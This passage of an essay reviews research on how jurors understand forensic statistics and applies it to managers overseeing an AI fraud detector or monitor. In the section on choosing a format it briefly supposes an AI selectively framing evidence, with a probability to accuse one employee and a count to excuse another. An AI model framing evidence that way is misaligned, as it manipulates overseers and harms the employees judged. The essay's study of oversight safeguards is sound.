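Nance and Morris (2002) tested such a chart with former jurors and members of jury pools. Morrison and colleagues report that 9% of participants who saw the ratio and the chart gave the answer the researchers took as a sign of the prosecutor's fallacy, about the same as the 8% who saw only the ratio. But that answer, 96%, is also what the chart shows for someone who starts at 50%, so some of the 9% may have been using the chart correctly.

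Three years later, the same researchers ran a large experiment with members of an Illinois jury pool, this time with a match probability of 1 in 40,000. In *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence*, Nance and Morris (2005) found that jurors tended to undervalue the match, but that some ways of presenting and explaining the probability reduced this undervaluation without encouraging fallacies that would exaggerate the evidence. This is more promising than Koehler's result because the change moved people towards the right answer. Jurors still greatly undervalued the match, however, with the median participant treating the evidence as if its likelihood ratio were 7.

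A chart's rows also need to cover the right range. Charts like those in Nance and Morris's experiments can list starting probabilities from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. For a likelihood ratio of 40,000, every row from 5% upwards ends above 99.9%, so most readers learn only that they should be nearly certain. The answer is in real doubt only for starting probabilities between the first two rows. In the expense-account example, the starting chance of fraud is 0.05% and the pattern of claims has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. A manager who used the 5% row because it was the closest above zero would put the chance of fraud at 98%, when the correct answer is one third.

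### Records of past accuracy

An expert can tell jurors how often examiners get such comparisons right, instead of how rare a feature is. Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen (2022) compared this approach with likelihood ratios in *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence*. In their first experiment, cited earlier with its 2023 publication date, people hardly distinguished likelihood ratios above 550.

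The 738 participants, nearly all in England, read about a murder and a fingerprint on the victim's windowsill. Half read a likelihood ratio, which ranged from 5 to at least 550,000. The other half read that examiners had judged 100 pairs of prints from the same person and 100 pairs from different people. The examiners judged 99 pairs of each kind correctly in the strongest version and only half correctly in the weakest.

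People responded more to differences in the strength of the evidence when they read the examiners' record than when they read a likelihood ratio. A better record made them surer that the print was the suspect's and that he was the murderer. A higher likelihood ratio made them only somewhat surer about the print and did not significantly change their estimates of guilt.

The comparison is less favourable to accuracy records than it looks because, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, the two sets of numbers describe different strengths of evidence. A record of 50% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1, which is no evidence, and a record of 99% corresponds to a ratio of 99. People could also copy the accuracy rate as their answer, since both are on a 0-to-100 scale. In the second experiment, people who saw only a record of 63% put the chance that the print was the suspect's at 62.8% on average.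 They may have worked this out, since 63% is the correct answer for someone who starts at even odds, but we cannot tell from the experiment whether they did or just copied the number.

That experiment, with 499 participants, also tested what happens when people see both kinds of number. The likelihood ratio was always 5.5 million.

| What participants saw | Average estimate that the print was the suspect's |
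|---|---|
| Record of 63% accuracy | 63% |
| Record of 63% accuracy and the likelihood ratio | 66% |
| Likelihood ratio alone | 84% |
| Record of 99% accuracy and the likelihood ratio | 90% |

Adding the likelihood ratio to an accuracy record made no significant difference to these estimates. Participants were right to use the record, because it gave them information that the likelihood ratio had left out. If examiners wrongly declare a match for 37 of every 100 pairs of prints from different people, their report of a match has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7, however rare the print's features are supposed to be.

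Real accuracy records can be much better than 63% and still give likelihood ratios far below the millions. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a test in which fingerprint examiners declared a match for 409 of 444 same-source pairs and 3 of 444 different-source pairs, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 136.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe their format as natural frequencies, which are useful because they reflect the real base rate. But their counts come from a test with 100 matching and 100 non-matching pairs, so they reflect a 50% base rate that the testers chose. A reader who divides the 99 correct matches by the 100 reported matches gets 99%, which is right only if half of real comparisons involve the same person.

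The same thing could mislead someone who oversees an AI monitor. Suppose in a test the monitor caught 99 of 100 harmful emails and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 harmless ones. In a company with 20,000 emails a day, 2 of them harmful, it would flag about 200 harmless emails along with the 2 harmful ones, so only about 1% of flagged emails would be harmful.

### The dispute over the best format

Morrison and colleagues conclude that research has not identified a best format, while Hoffrage and colleagues recommend natural frequencies and Ribeiro and colleagues favour accuracy records. They disagree partly over which experiments to consider. Morrison and colleagues included only papers that tested numerical likelihood ratios, which excluded the German study of natural frequencies. They used the results on likelihood ratios from Ribeiro and colleagues. Their conclusion therefore covers likelihood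 ratios, match probabilities and verbal phrases, and it is well supported for those formats.

Natural frequencies also conflict with Morrison and colleagues' view that experts should report only the strength of the evidence, because using natural frequencies means stating a base rate. In the German experiment, the expert in effect told participants to start with 10 million possible culprits, a decision many courts would see as the jury's. A company that uses an AI system to look for fraud doesn't divide roles this way, and it may know better than any individual manager how common fraud is. Natural frequencies are therefore easier to justify in AI oversight than in court.

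Some experiments may also miss differences between formats because most participants give ratings near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for a better format to show an effect. In *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (Rogers and Vanderplas, 2023), 569 people read testimony about whether a bullet came from a defendant's gun. Some versions added the results of a bullet-matching algorithm, and some added pictures and charts. Participants overwhelmingly gave high ratings for reliability and credibility in every version.

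Research on health risks provides a check on findings about forensic evidence. *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* (Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, 2021), a review by nine experts, found that the best format depends on the task. Frequencies and percentages both work for the chance of a single event, as long as it is clear which group of people the figure describes. Percentages make it easier to compare two risks, but people find percentages below 1% harder to understand than frequencies such as 1 in 1,000.

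The review advises against the "1 in x" form because it makes risks seem slightly but consistently larger. If the same is true of forensic evidence, "1 in 1,000" should make a coincidental match seem more likely than "0.1%" does, and so weaken the case against the suspect. Koehler found a much bigger effect in the same direction, perhaps because he also shifted attention from the suspect to other people.

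Health researchers have disagreed about natural frequencies too. *What are natural frequencies?* (Gigerenzer, 2011) discusses two articles from the same year, one of which found natural frequencies easier to understand than probabilities, while the other advised against using them to describe the benefits and harms of treatment. Gigerenzer attributes the contradiction to different definitions of the term. Natural frequencies may also help less with some tasks than others. They simplify combining a base rate with an error rate, which is necessary for judging a positive medical test, a forensic match or an AI monitor's flag, but not for comparing the risks of two drugs.

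### Choosing the format for an overseer

An AI system that has found a suspicious expense account could present the same evidence in either of these ways:

| Format | The AI's claim |
|---|---|
| Single-case probability | "If this employee were honest, there would be only a 0.1% chance of seeing this pattern" |
| Natural frequencies | "About 5 of our 10,000 accounts are fraudulent, and all 5 show this pattern. So do about 10 honest ones" |

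The manager can see from the second claim that 5 of 15 such accounts are fraudulent. If the German results apply here, managers who read it should be much more likely to find the right answer and less likely to dismiss an employee because of the pattern alone. No study described here has tested this on people who oversee AI.

Whoever writes the claim can also choose the population. Among 50 honest employees in a department, one would expect 0.05 accounts with this pattern, which makes the account look damning. Among 2 million honest employees across an industry, one would expect 2,000, which makes it look ordinary. Both statements are true. Krämer and Gigerenzer (2005), in *How to Confuse with Statistics*, say that conditional probabilities confuse people and so help others to lie with statistics, and they suggest that other formats can expose the deception. But counts can mislead too, as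 the choice of population shows.

As a safeguard, the company could set the format before the AI examines any accounts. It could require the AI to report how many fraudulent and how many honest accounts show the pattern, always out of the same 10,000 accounts, whether it is arguing for or against fraud. This would prevent the AI from using a single-case probability to accuse one employee and a count to excuse another.

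The company would still have to decide which base rate to use, and often nobody knows how many accounts are fraudulent. The report could then give several possibilities, as a conversion chart does, but with rows in the relevant range:

| Fraudulent accounts among 10,000 | Fraudulent accounts with the pattern | Honest accounts with the pattern | Chance that this account is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
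| 1 | 1 | About 10 | 9% |
| 5 | 5 | About 10 | 33% |
| 50 | 50 | About 10 | 83% |

A manager who saw these rows would know that the decision depends on how common fraud is, and could investigate that before accusing anyone.

An experiment on such a rule would need cases with different correct answers. For example, some managers could judge a company where 5 of 10,000 accounts are fraudulent, and others one where 500 are. An account with the same pattern would have a one-third chance of being fraudulent in the first company and a 98% chance in the second. If the fixed format improves accuracy, managers who use it should be more cautious about the first company but no less confident about the second. If they become more cautious about both, the format has only made them harder to persuade.

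## Error rates, independence and trust in whoever supplies the number

A random-match probability of one in a million is the chance of a coincidental match and doesn't account for laboratory error. Koehler therefore argues that the evidence before a jury is a report of a match, much like an eyewitness's report of seeing the suspect. If the laboratory wrongly reports a match in one of every hundred comparisons of samples from different people, the one-in-a-million figure makes almost no difference to the strength of the evidence.

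### Coincidence plus laboratory error

Someone who did not leave the trace can face a reported match in two ways. Their profile may match by coincidence, which has the random-match probability. Or their profile may differ from the trace and the laboratory may report a match anyway. Adding the two gives:

chance of a reported match for a non-source = random-match probability + false-positive rate × (1 − random-match probability)

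Among a million people who did not leave the trace, a test with a random-match probability of one in a million would produce about one coincidental match. A laboratory with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 would also report matches for about 10,000 of the others, so the chance of a reported match for someone who did not leave the trace is about 1 in 100. If the laboratory never misses a true match, the likelihood ratio is about 100 instead of a million. Lowering the random-match probability to one in a billion would leave the ratio at about 100, but cutting the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 would raise it to nearly 1,000.

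In the expense-account example, 1 honest account in 1,000 has the suspicious pattern. Suppose the AI also reports the pattern in 1% of the honest accounts that lack it. The chance that it reports the pattern for an honest account is 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999, or about 1.1%, so the likelihood ratio falls from 1,000 to 91. Among the 10,000 accounts, the AI reports the pattern for all 5 fraudulent ones and about 110 honest ones. The probability that a reported account is fraudulent falls from one third to about 4%.

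The formula needs the false-positive rate, which can be much lower than the overall error rate. In the 1989 article on juries, Thompson mentions proficiency tests in which analysts misclassified 1% to 6% of genetic markers in blood and semen. Such a mistake can make two matching samples look different, which is a false negative. The errors of an AI that misreads 1% of accounts might likewise be mostly failures to spot the pattern.

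False matches happen. *The Impact of Narrative Consistency on Jurors' Utilization of DNA Evidence* (Reiser, 2015) describes the case of Timothy Durham, whom a jury convicted of raping a child in 1991. The prosecution had a tentative identification and a DNA match. Eleven alibi witnesses testified for Durham. More than three years after the conviction, a new test showed that the DNA was not his and matched a convicted serial rapist.

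Koehler and two colleagues estimated how often DNA laboratories report false matches, using tests from 1988 to 1994 on samples of known origin. Across five sets of results, the rate ranged from one in several hundred to one in several thousand. The likelihood ratio for a reported match was therefore at most in the hundreds or thousands, at a time when some experts were claiming millions or billions. Most of the errors were human mistakes, such as mislabelling or contaminating samples. Reiser cites a far worse result from the same research, 18 false matches among 223 non-matching pairs, which is outside Koehler's range. All these tests are more than 30 years old, so they don't show how often laboratories make mistakes today.

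Experts have disagreed about whether to combine the two rates. In 1996 a committee of the US National Research Council argued that combining them is inappropriate because nobody can reliably identify the probability of error in a particular case. Bruce Weir, a statistician who testified for the prosecution at O. J. Simpson's trial, said, "I reject the notion of error rates in case work."

Koehler replies that every laboratory can find reasons to think it did better than average in a given case, such as an experienced analyst or a clean sample, but they can't all be better than average. He compares this to newlyweds who ignore the divorce rate because they love each other. A laboratory's own record would be a better guide than the industry's, but it needs to cover many tests, because ten tests without an error are consistent with an error rate as high as 26%.

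Koehler has the stronger argument, because leaving out an unknown error rate amounts to setting it at zero. Still, the committee is right that an industry average could be badly wrong for one case. DNA-VIEW, a website about DNA identification, suggests a way to acknowledge possible error without giving a number. It says the chance of a false match is impossible to quantify but often much larger than the chance of a coincidence, so it proposes the wording "same source, or (unlikely) error".

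### What people do with two rates

In an experiment by Koehler, Chia and Lindsey (1995), the random-match probability was one in a billion and the laboratory's error rate was 2% or 0.1%. Kaye and colleagues report that mock jurors who saw only the random-match probability convicted twice as often as those who received the error rate or a figure combining the two. The lower conviction rate was a change in the right direction, since a 2% error rate reduces the likelihood ratio from a billion to 50, but it does not show that any juror combined the random-match probability and the error rate correctly.

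Schklar and Diamond (1999) examined that step in *Juror Reactions to DNA Evidence*. They gave 219 students a two-page account of a sexual assault trial with one of seven versions of the DNA testimony, which stated the random-match probability, the laboratory's error rate or both. In one version, the chance of a coincidental match was 2% and the chance of a false positive was one in a billion; another version swapped these figures. Both versions have a likelihood ratio of about 50, because the formula treats the two rates alike. Multiplying the rates would give 1 in 50 billion, and averaging them would give 1%, half the correct figure of about 2%.

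The students combined the rates incorrectly and gave the evidence less weight than Bayes' rule requires. They also brought in their own beliefs about how often laboratories make mistakes or people tamper with evidence.

Other researchers found that a stated error rate had little effect, or the opposite of the effect they expected. Reiser told some mock jurors about the laboratory's error rate and found no sign that it mattered. CSAFE, an American centre for forensic statistics, reports in a research summary that an error rate changed the weight people gave to evidence only for fingerprint identifications. In their 2005 experiment, Nance and Morris told some jurors about a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which cuts the likelihood ratio from 40,000 to about 980. Yet where information about laboratory error had any effect, it made jurors more willing to convict.

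That result could be rational. A juror who had assumed that laboratories make this mistake once in 50 comparisons should trust the match more after hearing that the rate is 1 in 1,000. Even the median effective likelihood ratio of 7 would be reasonable for someone who put the chance of a false match at about 1 in 7. To find out whether reassurance explains the result, researchers would have to ask jurors what error rate they expect before telling them the real one.

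Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson (2013) found more encouraging results in *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?*. In two experiments, one with students and one with members of a county jury pool, estimates of guilt and verdicts changed appropriately with the probability of a false report. On average, people gave the DNA evidence about as much weight as Bayes' rule requires, but they gave it too much when a false report was much more likely than a coincidental match.

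This is compatible with the finding that people under-weight impressive numbers. Suppose the random-match probability is one in a trillion and the laboratory's false-positive rate is 1 in 100. A juror who treats the evidence as having a likelihood ratio of 1,000 gives it a billionth of the weight that the random-match probability alone would justify, but ten times the weight it should have once laboratory error is included.

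People reacted differently to an error rate across these experiments, but the results give little reason to expect that people will combine two rates correctly on their own. An expert or AI system that has both rates should report the combined figure.

### Reasonable distrust and plain mistakes

A juror may also suspect that someone planted the evidence. Thompson and Newman allowed for this when they calculated how much weight a match deserved. If F is the chance of a frame-up, C the chance of a coincidence and E the chance of a laboratory error, then:

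likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ [F + (1 − F) × (C + E × (1 − C))]

The largest of the three chances limits how strong the evidence can be, even if the other two are very small. Koehler gives an example from the Simpson trial, where the defence alleged that the police had planted blood. If a juror thought there was a 20% chance of this, the blood's likelihood ratio as evidence that Simpson had been at the scene could not exceed 5, however rare the DNA profile was.

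Distrust can also make it rational to treat very different numbers alike. Someone who thinks a laboratory reports false matches 1% of the time should treat a stated likelihood ratio of 10,000 as about 99 and a ratio of one million as about 100. So when mock jurors don't distinguish between high ratios, they may be reasoning well. But distrust can't explain why they often treat a ratio of one million as less than 10, unless they believe that false matches occur more than 10% of the time.

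Thompson and Newman found that participants made one clear mistake in the expert's favour, which was to trust the laboratory more when the match was rarer. The expert had conceded under cross-examination that the number covered only the chance of a coincidental match, not laboratory error or a frame-up. Participants still thought a laboratory error was less likely when the match was rarer, and a frame-up slightly less likely.

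The type of evidence mattered too. Participants convicted in 24% of the DNA cases and 10% of the shoeprint cases. Thompson and Newman suggest that people judge a technique's credibility by what they already know as well as by the chance of error, and that television and news reports have taught them to see DNA as proof. They proposed this after seeing the results and did not measure credibility. Similarly, the CSAFE summary says that jurors trust new techniques less, even when these are more reliable.

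Asking overseers how often they think the AI is wrong could separate distrust from misunderstanding. A manager who gives a weight of 10 to a pattern with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 is acting as if the AI wrongly reports that pattern for about 1 honest account in 10. If the manager believes this, the low weight is consistent with the belief, though the belief may be wrong. If the manager thinks the AI makes this error for only 1 honest account in 1,000, the weight should be about 500, and a weight of 10 means the manager has misunderstood the evidence or failed to use it.

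### Multiplying probabilities in *People v. Collins*

Experts often get very small probabilities by multiplying larger ones, as they do for DNA profiles. This product rule is valid only if the features are independent, meaning that knowing about one does not change the probability of another.

The best-known misuse of the rule in court is *People v. Collins*. In 1964 someone robbed an elderly woman in Los Angeles. Witnesses described a blonde woman with a ponytail, who left in a yellow car driven by a black man with a beard and a moustache. At the trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins, who fitted this description, the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain the product rule and then suggested these figures:

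| Feature | Assumed probability |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1 in 4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Woman with blonde hair | 1 in 3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |

The prosecutor multiplied six figures together to get 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted Malcolm Collins, but the Supreme Court of California overturned his conviction in 1968. The prosecutor had offered no evidence for any of the figures and no proof that the features were independent. Beards and moustaches, for example, are plainly not independent. Multiplying the prosecutor's figures for beards (1 in 10) and moustaches (1 in 4) gives 1 man in 40 with both. If 9 in 10 bearded men also have moustaches, the true figure is 9 in 100, nearly four times as high.

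The court also noted that the calculation left out the chance that the witnesses were mistaken or that the man had worn a false beard. Even if the figure were right, it would not be the chance that the Collinses were innocent. The court calculated that, in a large enough population, the chance that at least one other couple fitted the description could be about 40%. Squaring the probability of a single cot death in the Clark case also misused the product rule.

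The rule also has legitimate uses. Thompson's 1989 article describes early research on the band patterns in DNA prints. Researchers compared the prints of 20 unrelated people and found that about 21% of the bands in one print had a counterpart in the next. They multiplied 21% by itself 15 times to estimate the chance that two people would match on 15 bands. The article gives the result as one in 30 billion, but 21% works out at about one in 15 billion. Nobody could have observed so rare a match among 20 people, so the figure depended entirely on the bands being independent.

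Researchers can avoid assuming that characteristics are independent by counting complete matches. Two Canadian scientists compared thousands of hairs from 100 people on 23 characteristics, and hairs from different people matched on all of them about once in 4,500 comparisons. Other scientists heavily criticised the study. The method's drawback is that establishing a rate of one in a billion takes billions of comparisons.

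Whether the frequencies of separate features can safely be multiplied depends on the kind of evidence. According to an expert report cited in Thompson (2018), *How Should Forensic Scientists Present Source Conclusions?*, the features in a DNA test are independent, but the features of a fingerprint probably are not. This makes it much harder to say how rare a fingerprint is.

Repeated tests raise the same problem. Suppose each of two laboratories reports a false match 1% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would report one only once in 10,000 cases. But Koehler points out that if someone mislabels or contaminates a sample at the start, every laboratory that tests it may report the same false match. If half of each laboratory's errors arise this way, both will be wrong about once in 200 cases, so the second test adds much less than it seems to.

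Little is known about whether laypeople notice such dependence. Thompson and two colleagues presented a conference paper in 1987 on this question and on whether group discussion helps. Most later experiments on match statistics could not test this because they gave participants only one match. The closest evidence is that Thompson and Newman's participants saw a connection between the rarity of a profile and the chance of a laboratory error, although the two were unrelated.

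An AI could make the Collins mistake with expense accounts. Suppose it finds late meals, night-time taxis and weekend hotel stays, each of which appears in 1 honest account in 10. It multiplies the three rates to get 1 in 1,000. If the same honest employees have all three because they work nights, the true rate for the combination is 1 in 10. The likelihood ratio is then at most 10, and the probability of fraud is at most 0.5% instead of one third. A manager could not detect this mistake from "1 in 1,000" alone, but might think of night work if the three signs were listed separately.

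### Figures produced by software

Forensic examiners increasingly use software to calculate the strength of a match, which makes jurors' task more like overseeing AI. One such program, FRStat, calculates a likelihood ratio for a pair of fingerprints. According to Rogers and Vanderplas, Garrett and colleagues (2018) gave mock jurors FRStat ratios ranging from 10 to 100,000 and found no significant difference in how likely the jurors thought it was that the prints were the defendant's. Moderate distrust of the software would not justify giving such different ratios similar weight. Someone who expected it to be wrong 1% of the time should still give the highest ratio about 11 times the weight of the lowest.

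The program in Rogers and Vanderplas's experiment scans the scratches a gun barrel leaves on two bullets and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. All participants read a firearms examiner's testimony, and some also read the program's score and testimony from someone who had helped develop it. The score was 0.989 when the examiner declared a match, 0.34 when the examiner was unsure and 0.034 when the examiner ruled out a match.

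Adding the program made little difference to how likely participants thought it was that the gun or the defendant was involved. They followed the examiner's conclusion. When the examiner declared a match, 62% voted to convict, compared with 7% when the result was inconclusive and 5% when the examiner ruled out a match. Participants showed no sign of mistaking the score for the probability that the defendant's gun had fired the bullet.

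Participants said they understood the program less well than the examiner's method, but 250 of the 259 who rated the program's expert found the expert moderately or extremely credible. People may therefore trust an expert on a method they only partly understand. The program's result always matched the examiner's, so the experiment can't show which one people would follow if the two differed.

Software is especially useful for mixtures of DNA from more than one person. Probabilistic genotyping programs calculate how much more probable a mixture is if the suspect contributed to it than if an unknown person did. The result can depend on how many contributors the analyst assumes. At the Simpson trial, Weir testified that the genetic evidence indicated two contributors to one stain but that he could not rule out three. There seems to be little or no published research on how jurors respond to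 probabilistic genotyping, and the experiments on fingerprint and bullet software do not show whether people would ask about such assumptions.

### When nobody knows the AI's error rate

The error formula applies to an AI's claims exactly as it does to a laboratory's, but a company often does not know how frequently its AI reports something that isn't there. The table shows how much this matters for the expense accounts.

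| How often the AI reports the pattern when it is absent | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a reported account is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,000 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 91 | 4% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.5% |

The company could measure the false-report rate by running the AI on accounts that auditors have already cleared and that lack the pattern. If it makes no false reports in 300 of these, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, so the chance that a reported account is fraudulent could be from 4% to 33%. After 3,000 accounts without a false report, the range narrows to 20% to 33%. It is often easier to open the reported account and check for the pattern. This removes the AI's misreading from the calculation. A manager who cannot judge fraud may still be able to read a list of claims.

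Running the AI a second time is a weaker check, because if it misreads a foreign currency the first time, it will probably do so again. Another system built on the same model may make the same mistake, just as two laboratories can both report a wrong result if they test the same mislabelled sample.

We can only infer how overseers would react to an unknown error rate. The forensic results suggest that a striking figure such as "1 in a million" could make them less suspicious that the AI has misread the records. Steyvers and colleagues' experiments with language models are consistent with this, since longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without helping them tell which were right. Overseers might also trust a familiar system over a newer one with fewer errors. If so, a company that publishes a measured error rate could raise trust in a good system as well as lower it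 in a bad one.

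## Explanations, instruction and group deliberation

Courts can help jurors with statistics without changing the evidence. An expert can explain what a number means, the court can teach jurors basic statistics, and jurors can correct each other's mistakes when they deliberate. A company could offer the same kinds of help to people who oversee AI, and also give them software to do the arithmetic.

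### Explaining the likelihood ratio

Most researchers have shown people likelihood ratios without explaining them, which might account for the poor results. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) tested this in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?* Participants watched videoed expert testimony about a voice recording, with a likelihood ratio of 30 or 3,000. Some also heard the expert explain what the ratio meant and how to combine it with their prior odds.

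| Result | With explanation (232 people) | Without explanation (272 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Updated as Bayes' rule requires | 7 (3%) | 2 (0.7%) |
| Committed the prosecutor's fallacy | 31 (13%) | 47 (17%) |

Thompson and colleagues concluded that this was not convincing evidence that the explanation helped. Both differences are in the right direction, but either could be due to chance. The second row is consistent with the explanation having cut the fallacy rate by 10 percentage points or raised it by 2.

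The table leaves out people who started at even odds and ended with odds equal to the likelihood ratio, because from even odds the correct answer and the fallacious one are the same. Many participants started at even odds, perhaps because of how the researchers asked. They first asked whether the speaker was more likely to be the suspect, more likely to be someone else, or equally likely to be either. They recorded "equally likely" as odds of 1 to 1 without asking for a number.

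Morrison and colleagues recommend using cases that lead people to start well below even odds. If the prior odds were 1 to 50, the correct posterior odds would be 30 to 50, a probability of 38%, while the fallacy would still give 97%.

The explanation may have misled people. Its first worked example used even prior odds and a likelihood ratio of 4, so the posterior odds were the same as the ratio. Participants also had to apply the method to a much larger ratio than the example's. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence against explanations in general, and an explanation that worked through the actual ratio from low prior odds might do better.

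Some participants may have understood the ratio and chosen to discount it. Those with a higher opinion of the expert and the methods tended to give the evidence more weight. Morrison and colleagues suggest asking people both what odds they believe and what the odds would be if they applied Bayes' rule to the expert's number. An overseer who answers the second question correctly but believes different odds distrusts the AI's number, and more teaching about probability would not change that.

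### An 18-minute tutorial

A longer lesson had a much clearer effect on what people knew. *Improving jury understanding and use of expert DNA evidence* (Goodman-Delahunty and Hewson, 2010), published by the Australian Institute of Criminology, tested an 18-minute tutorial on DNA profiling and random-match probabilities that started with the simplest ideas and built up to harder ones. The 470 mock jurors followed a 35-minute online homicide trial, based on a real case, in which the non-DNA evidence was weak. For six of the seven groups, an expert reported a DNA match and gave the tutorial as part of the testimony. The seventh group learned that the DNA tests were inconclusive.

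Participants answered 24% of questions about DNA evidence correctly before the trial and 61% after the tutorial. They could apply what they had learned to new questions, and they gained most on the simpler material.

The tutorial's effect on verdicts is harder to judge because everyone who heard about the match also received the tutorial. The participants who knew least about DNA after the trial were the most likely to convict. This might suggest that the tutorial prevented some unjustified convictions, but we don't know how participants would have voted without it. Trust in DNA evidence fell after the expert testified. That is an improvement only if people trusted it too much beforehand, but mock jurors usually give a match too little weight.

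How the expert presented the tutorial also mattered. Less knowledgeable participants convicted more often than the others when the expert only spoke, but not when the expert also used visual aids. This comparison is more informative because both versions had the same content.

Participants who found the expert evidence easier to understand had learned less, and participants' confidence in their verdicts was unrelated to how much they knew. A company that trains overseers should therefore test them on new cases instead of asking whether the training was clear.

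Simply warning people about evidence may have less effect than teaching them about it. Goodman-Delahunty and Hewson cite a 2006 study in which judges' instructions to be cautious about DNA evidence had a negligible effect on how culpable mock jurors thought the defendant was.

### Notebooks, checklists and questions

Dann, Hans and Kaye tested other aids in an unusually realistic experiment, described in the National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2005). In it, 480 people called for jury duty in Delaware watched a 70-minute video of a bank-robbery trial and then deliberated in 60 juries of eight.

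Two hairs in the robber's sweatshirt matched the defendant's mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers and share with everyone in the same maternal line. An FBI expert said the test would exclude 99.98% of white men, leaving about 6 in the area who could be the source. The defence's expert put the number at 57 by also counting near matches, because hairs from the same person can differ slightly.

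Some juries received no aids, and others could use one or more of these:

- They could take notes, and 88% of jurors did.
- They could send questions to an expert through the judge, but only 22% of those allowed to ask did so.
- They could follow a checklist of questions about the DNA evidence, which 85% of those who had it said they reviewed while deliberating.
- They could consult a notebook containing the experts' slides, a glossary and the checklist. Of those who had one, 92% said it helped them remember and understand the case.

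The aids were more popular than effective. Before deliberating, jurors with aids understood the evidence no better than those without, and after deliberating, juries with aids still did not differ significantly from juries with none. The researchers found some benefits when they compared everyone who had a notebook with everyone who didn't, and likewise for the checklist. But they ran several comparisons, which makes it more likely that some would favour the aids by chance. The National Institute of Justice's abstract of the final report describes the results as mixed. Jurors who used their notebooks or checklists did better than those who ignored them, perhaps because they were more motivated to begin with.

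The checklist may have helped too little with the hardest step. Its questions covered whether the laboratory had typed the hairs correctly, whether they matched, how many local men could have left them, and then how likely the defendant was to be the source. It didn't explain how to get from the number of matching men to that probability, which is where people commit both the prosecutor's fallacy and the defense attorney's fallacy. A checklist for AI overseers could include a question about the base rate at this point and show how to combine it with the evidence.

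### What jurors told each other

In a questionnaire, 40% of the jurors agreed that the match was worthless because other people could have left the hairs, but Kaye and colleagues estimate that perhaps 16% committed the prosecutor's fallacy.

The 16% is a rough estimate, calculated as the difference between two groups of jurors. Of the jurors who accepted that the test excluded at least 99% of people, 55% also agreed that there was about a 1% chance that someone else had committed the crime. But 39% of the jurors who had not accepted the 99% figure agreed with this too, and they can't have got the 1% by subtracting 99% from 100%.

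The defence lawyer had argued that the match was worthless, which may be why so many jurors agreed. According to Kaye and colleagues, the prosecution did not suggest the opposite fallacy. The National Institute of Justice's article says it did, which would make the comparison fairer.

Few jurors argued during deliberations that the match was worthless. More often they said, defensibly, that the other matching men left a reasonable doubt. One juror replied that not all of the 57 men were six feet tall with a scar on the face, as the robber was, and that the DNA match "really narrows it down".

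The juror was right to combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose the description and other evidence would fit 1 local man in 100, whatever his DNA type. Of the 56 other men who match, an average of 0.56 would also fit, so the defendant would be about 64% likely to be the robber. With the FBI's figure of 6 men, the probability would be about 95%. A discussion like this can correct the defense attorney's fallacy without anyone using a formula.

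Some of the jurors' other objections were much stronger than others. One juror pointed out that the FBI's database might not represent the local population, which was a serious problem because the FBI had not drawn a random sample. Another dismissed the database because "5,000 is nothing". This objection is weak because finding no matches among 5,071 people is consistent with a true frequency of up to about 0.06%, so the test would still exclude more than 99.9% of men. In a group, jurors who can't tell which objection is stronger may adopt either one.

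The National Institute of Justice reports that deliberation generally improved understanding of the DNA evidence. In *Science in the jury box*, Hans, Kaye and colleagues describe the jurors' comprehension as moderately good overall and better among the more educated. But a quarter of jurors thought contamination was likely, although neither side had presented any evidence of it.

Deliberation also made jurors more confident that the defendant was guilty. The average estimate rose from 69% to 75% and the median from 80% to 90%, and fewer people answered 50%. Kaye and colleagues suggest that jurors had discussed how to combine the DNA with the other evidence. The case had no known correct answer and each jury needed a unanimous verdict, so the rise could also reflect pressure to agree.

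Real trials have the same problem, so researchers have often compared juries' verdicts with the verdicts judges would have given. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) cites a classic American study in which judge and jury agreed in 78% of criminal trials. Hans adds that judges may understand science no better than jurors and are prone to many of the same biases, so agreement does not prove that a verdict was right.

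### Voting compared with discussion

AI researchers can measure accuracy directly by choosing questions with known answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, did this in five experiments with 507 people. The questions were about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as whether American policy in the 1970s had limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded exploratory research. In the debate experiments, participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two AI systems, and chose again, rating their confidence from 0 to 100 each time.

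Some participants then discussed the question for 3 to 10 minutes in small groups with a neutral coordinator. Others discussed it in writing with two AI models. The researchers also grouped individual answers afterwards and calculated what each group would have decided by a simple majority vote or by one weighted by confidence.

| Method | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate | Correct after discussion |
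|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | No discussion |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | No discussion |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The first two rows count group decisions and the last two count individual answers. Confidence-weighted voting produced the highest accuracy, but both it and simple voting improved by 19.4 percentage points after the debate. The percentages are consistent with 72 groups, in which case the weighted vote would have been right in only two more groups than the simple vote, which is little evidence for weighting by confidence. Neither discussion among people nor discussion with the AI models made a significant difference.

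Reading the debate accounts for most of the improvement, since individuals were also more accurate afterwards. Voting then added a little. If each of three people has a probability p of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

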